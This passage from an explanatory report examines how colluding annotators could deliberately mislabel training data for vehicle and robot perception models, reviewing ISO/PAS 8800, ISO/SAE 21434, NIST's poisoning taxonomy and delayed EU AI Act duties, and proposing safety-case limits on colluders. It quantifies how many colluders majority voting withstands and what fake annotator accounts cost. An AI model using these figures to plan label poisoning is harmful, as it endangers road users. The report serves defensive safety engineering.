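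The same paper reviews methods for finding dataset hazards, including failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part could fail and what would follow. The paper warns that this method may miss interactions between failures. Collusion is such an interaction. An engineer who considers one false vote among three would conclude that the other two correct it, and might never consider two false votes cast together.

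The standard also calls for datasets to be independent of each other. According to the paper, this means preventing information from leaking between them through shared sources or collection methods. Its examples of violations are neighboring video frames split between training and test data, and data gathered only on the same streets in the same weather. Neither example involves annotators, so a training set from Munich and a test set from Lyon would avoid both problems even if the same colluders labeled them.

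The broader ISO/IEC 5259 series of standards on data quality for machine learning applies to any industry and includes guidance on organizing labeling. Data quality and protection from sabotage overlap, but a process designed to reduce average error can still leave a rare class vulnerable to deliberate mislabeling.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, engineers list what needs protecting, work out how someone could deliberately attack it, and rate how serious and how feasible each attack is. A carmaker could put its training labels on that list. The feasibility rating would depend partly on what an annotator account costs and whether annotators can choose their images. The analysis would also have to cover the labeling vendor, which may be several contracts away from the carmaker.

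The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) treats control over labels as a distinct capability. Ruining a whole model by flipping labels may require changing a large percentage of the data, and ordinary performance measures usually reveal the damage. But flipping a few labels is an effective way to change the model's output on chosen cases. Because this is so easy for an attacker who controls labels, researchers have mostly studied the harder problem in which the attacker can't change them. This may be why dishonest annotators have been studied less than the threat deserves.

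NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites a proof that defenses against attacks on a whole subgroup of the data have some limits that can't be overcome. It suggests access controls, checks on the data, and records that prove where data came from and that nobody has altered it since. Such records would expose a reviewer who secretly changes labels, but not colluding annotators, whose false labels would be recorded exactly as they submitted them. The NIST document provides guidance and a common vocabulary, so it doesn't set a minimum standard for labeling projects.

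### What EU law requires, and when

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to build such a process. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10 includes labeling among the data preparation steps that developers of high-risk systems must manage properly. It also calls for training, validation and test data to be as free of errors as possible. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Read together, the two articles cover accidental and deliberate label errors, but neither specifies how many dishonest annotators a process has to withstand.

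These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software for hiring.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which Annex I lists.

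The second date doesn't bring cars under Articles 10 and 15. The laws on approving motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 10 and 15 aren't among them. The European Union says in the recitals of the Omnibus that the separate product laws will "in due course" include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, but it gives no date there for vehicles.

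Many robots are now in the same position, because the Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the part of the Omnibus that amends other product laws, requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Carmakers and robot makers may therefore not have a directly binding rule on labels for some time.

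Even where the Act applies, its definition of testing data doesn't specify whether different people must label that data. Osborne Clarke's text defines it as data for "an independent evaluation" of a system before its release.

The recitals also let a maker keep selling units of a system without meeting the new requirements if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the relevant date and the design doesn't change significantly. A system whose perception model was trained on corrupted labels in 2026 could be sold under this exemption.

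### A stated number of colluders in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. ISO/PAS 8800 is built around such arguments, and Hawkins works through an example, starting from the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this number, Hawkins derives a requirement that the detector find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 m, then a minimum detection score of 0.90, and then requirements on the data. One of these requires each box to contain the whole sign, including any hidden part.

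A requirement about colluders could join the data requirements. For the invented project, it might read:

> At most 50 of the 500 annotator accounts coordinate their answers. Together they cast at most 10% of the votes on images of pedestrians at dusk. They can't choose their images or see other votes, and no single reviewer can change a label. Under these conditions, there is a 95% probability that collusion flips at most 37 of the 1,000 labels.

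The limit is 37 rather than the average of 28 because random assignment sometimes favors the colluders. This figure doesn't include honest mistakes, so the safety case needs a separate estimate of those.

This wording makes the claim testable. Assignment logs show whether annotators could choose images, and access records show who could change labels. If the workforce shrinks from 500 to 300 and the 50 colluders stay, the number of labels they can expect to control rises from 28 to 74. If the workforce stays the same but the colluders work twice as fast as the others, it rises to 87. Either change breaks the 10% condition, so the expected number should be recalculated.

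The requester can also start from the damage it can accept and calculate how many colluders a given number of votes withstands. If false labels must stay below about 1% of the dusk images, three votes per image withstand about 29 colluders, five votes about 53 and seven votes about 71. If the plausible number of colluders is higher than that, the requester should have trusted staff label the class. The acceptable damage is the least certain part of this calculation, because the evidence on how false labels lead to missed objects comes mostly from tiny photographs, not from images of pedestrians at dusk.

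Nobody has measured how many colluders a real workforce contains, so designers have to estimate how many an attacker could plausibly arrange. On an open platform, 50 accounts would cost at most $7,500 at the prices quoted to AlgorithmWatch, so a safety case that assumed only five colluders would be hard to defend. A small team of vetted employees might justify a lower number than an open platform would.

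A rehearsal would provide better evidence than any of these estimates. The requester could place 25 trusted people among the annotators, have them give agreed false answers on dusk images, and see how many false labels survive and whether anyone notices. The staff who run the checks shouldn't know in advance, and the requester would have to correct every planted label before training begins.
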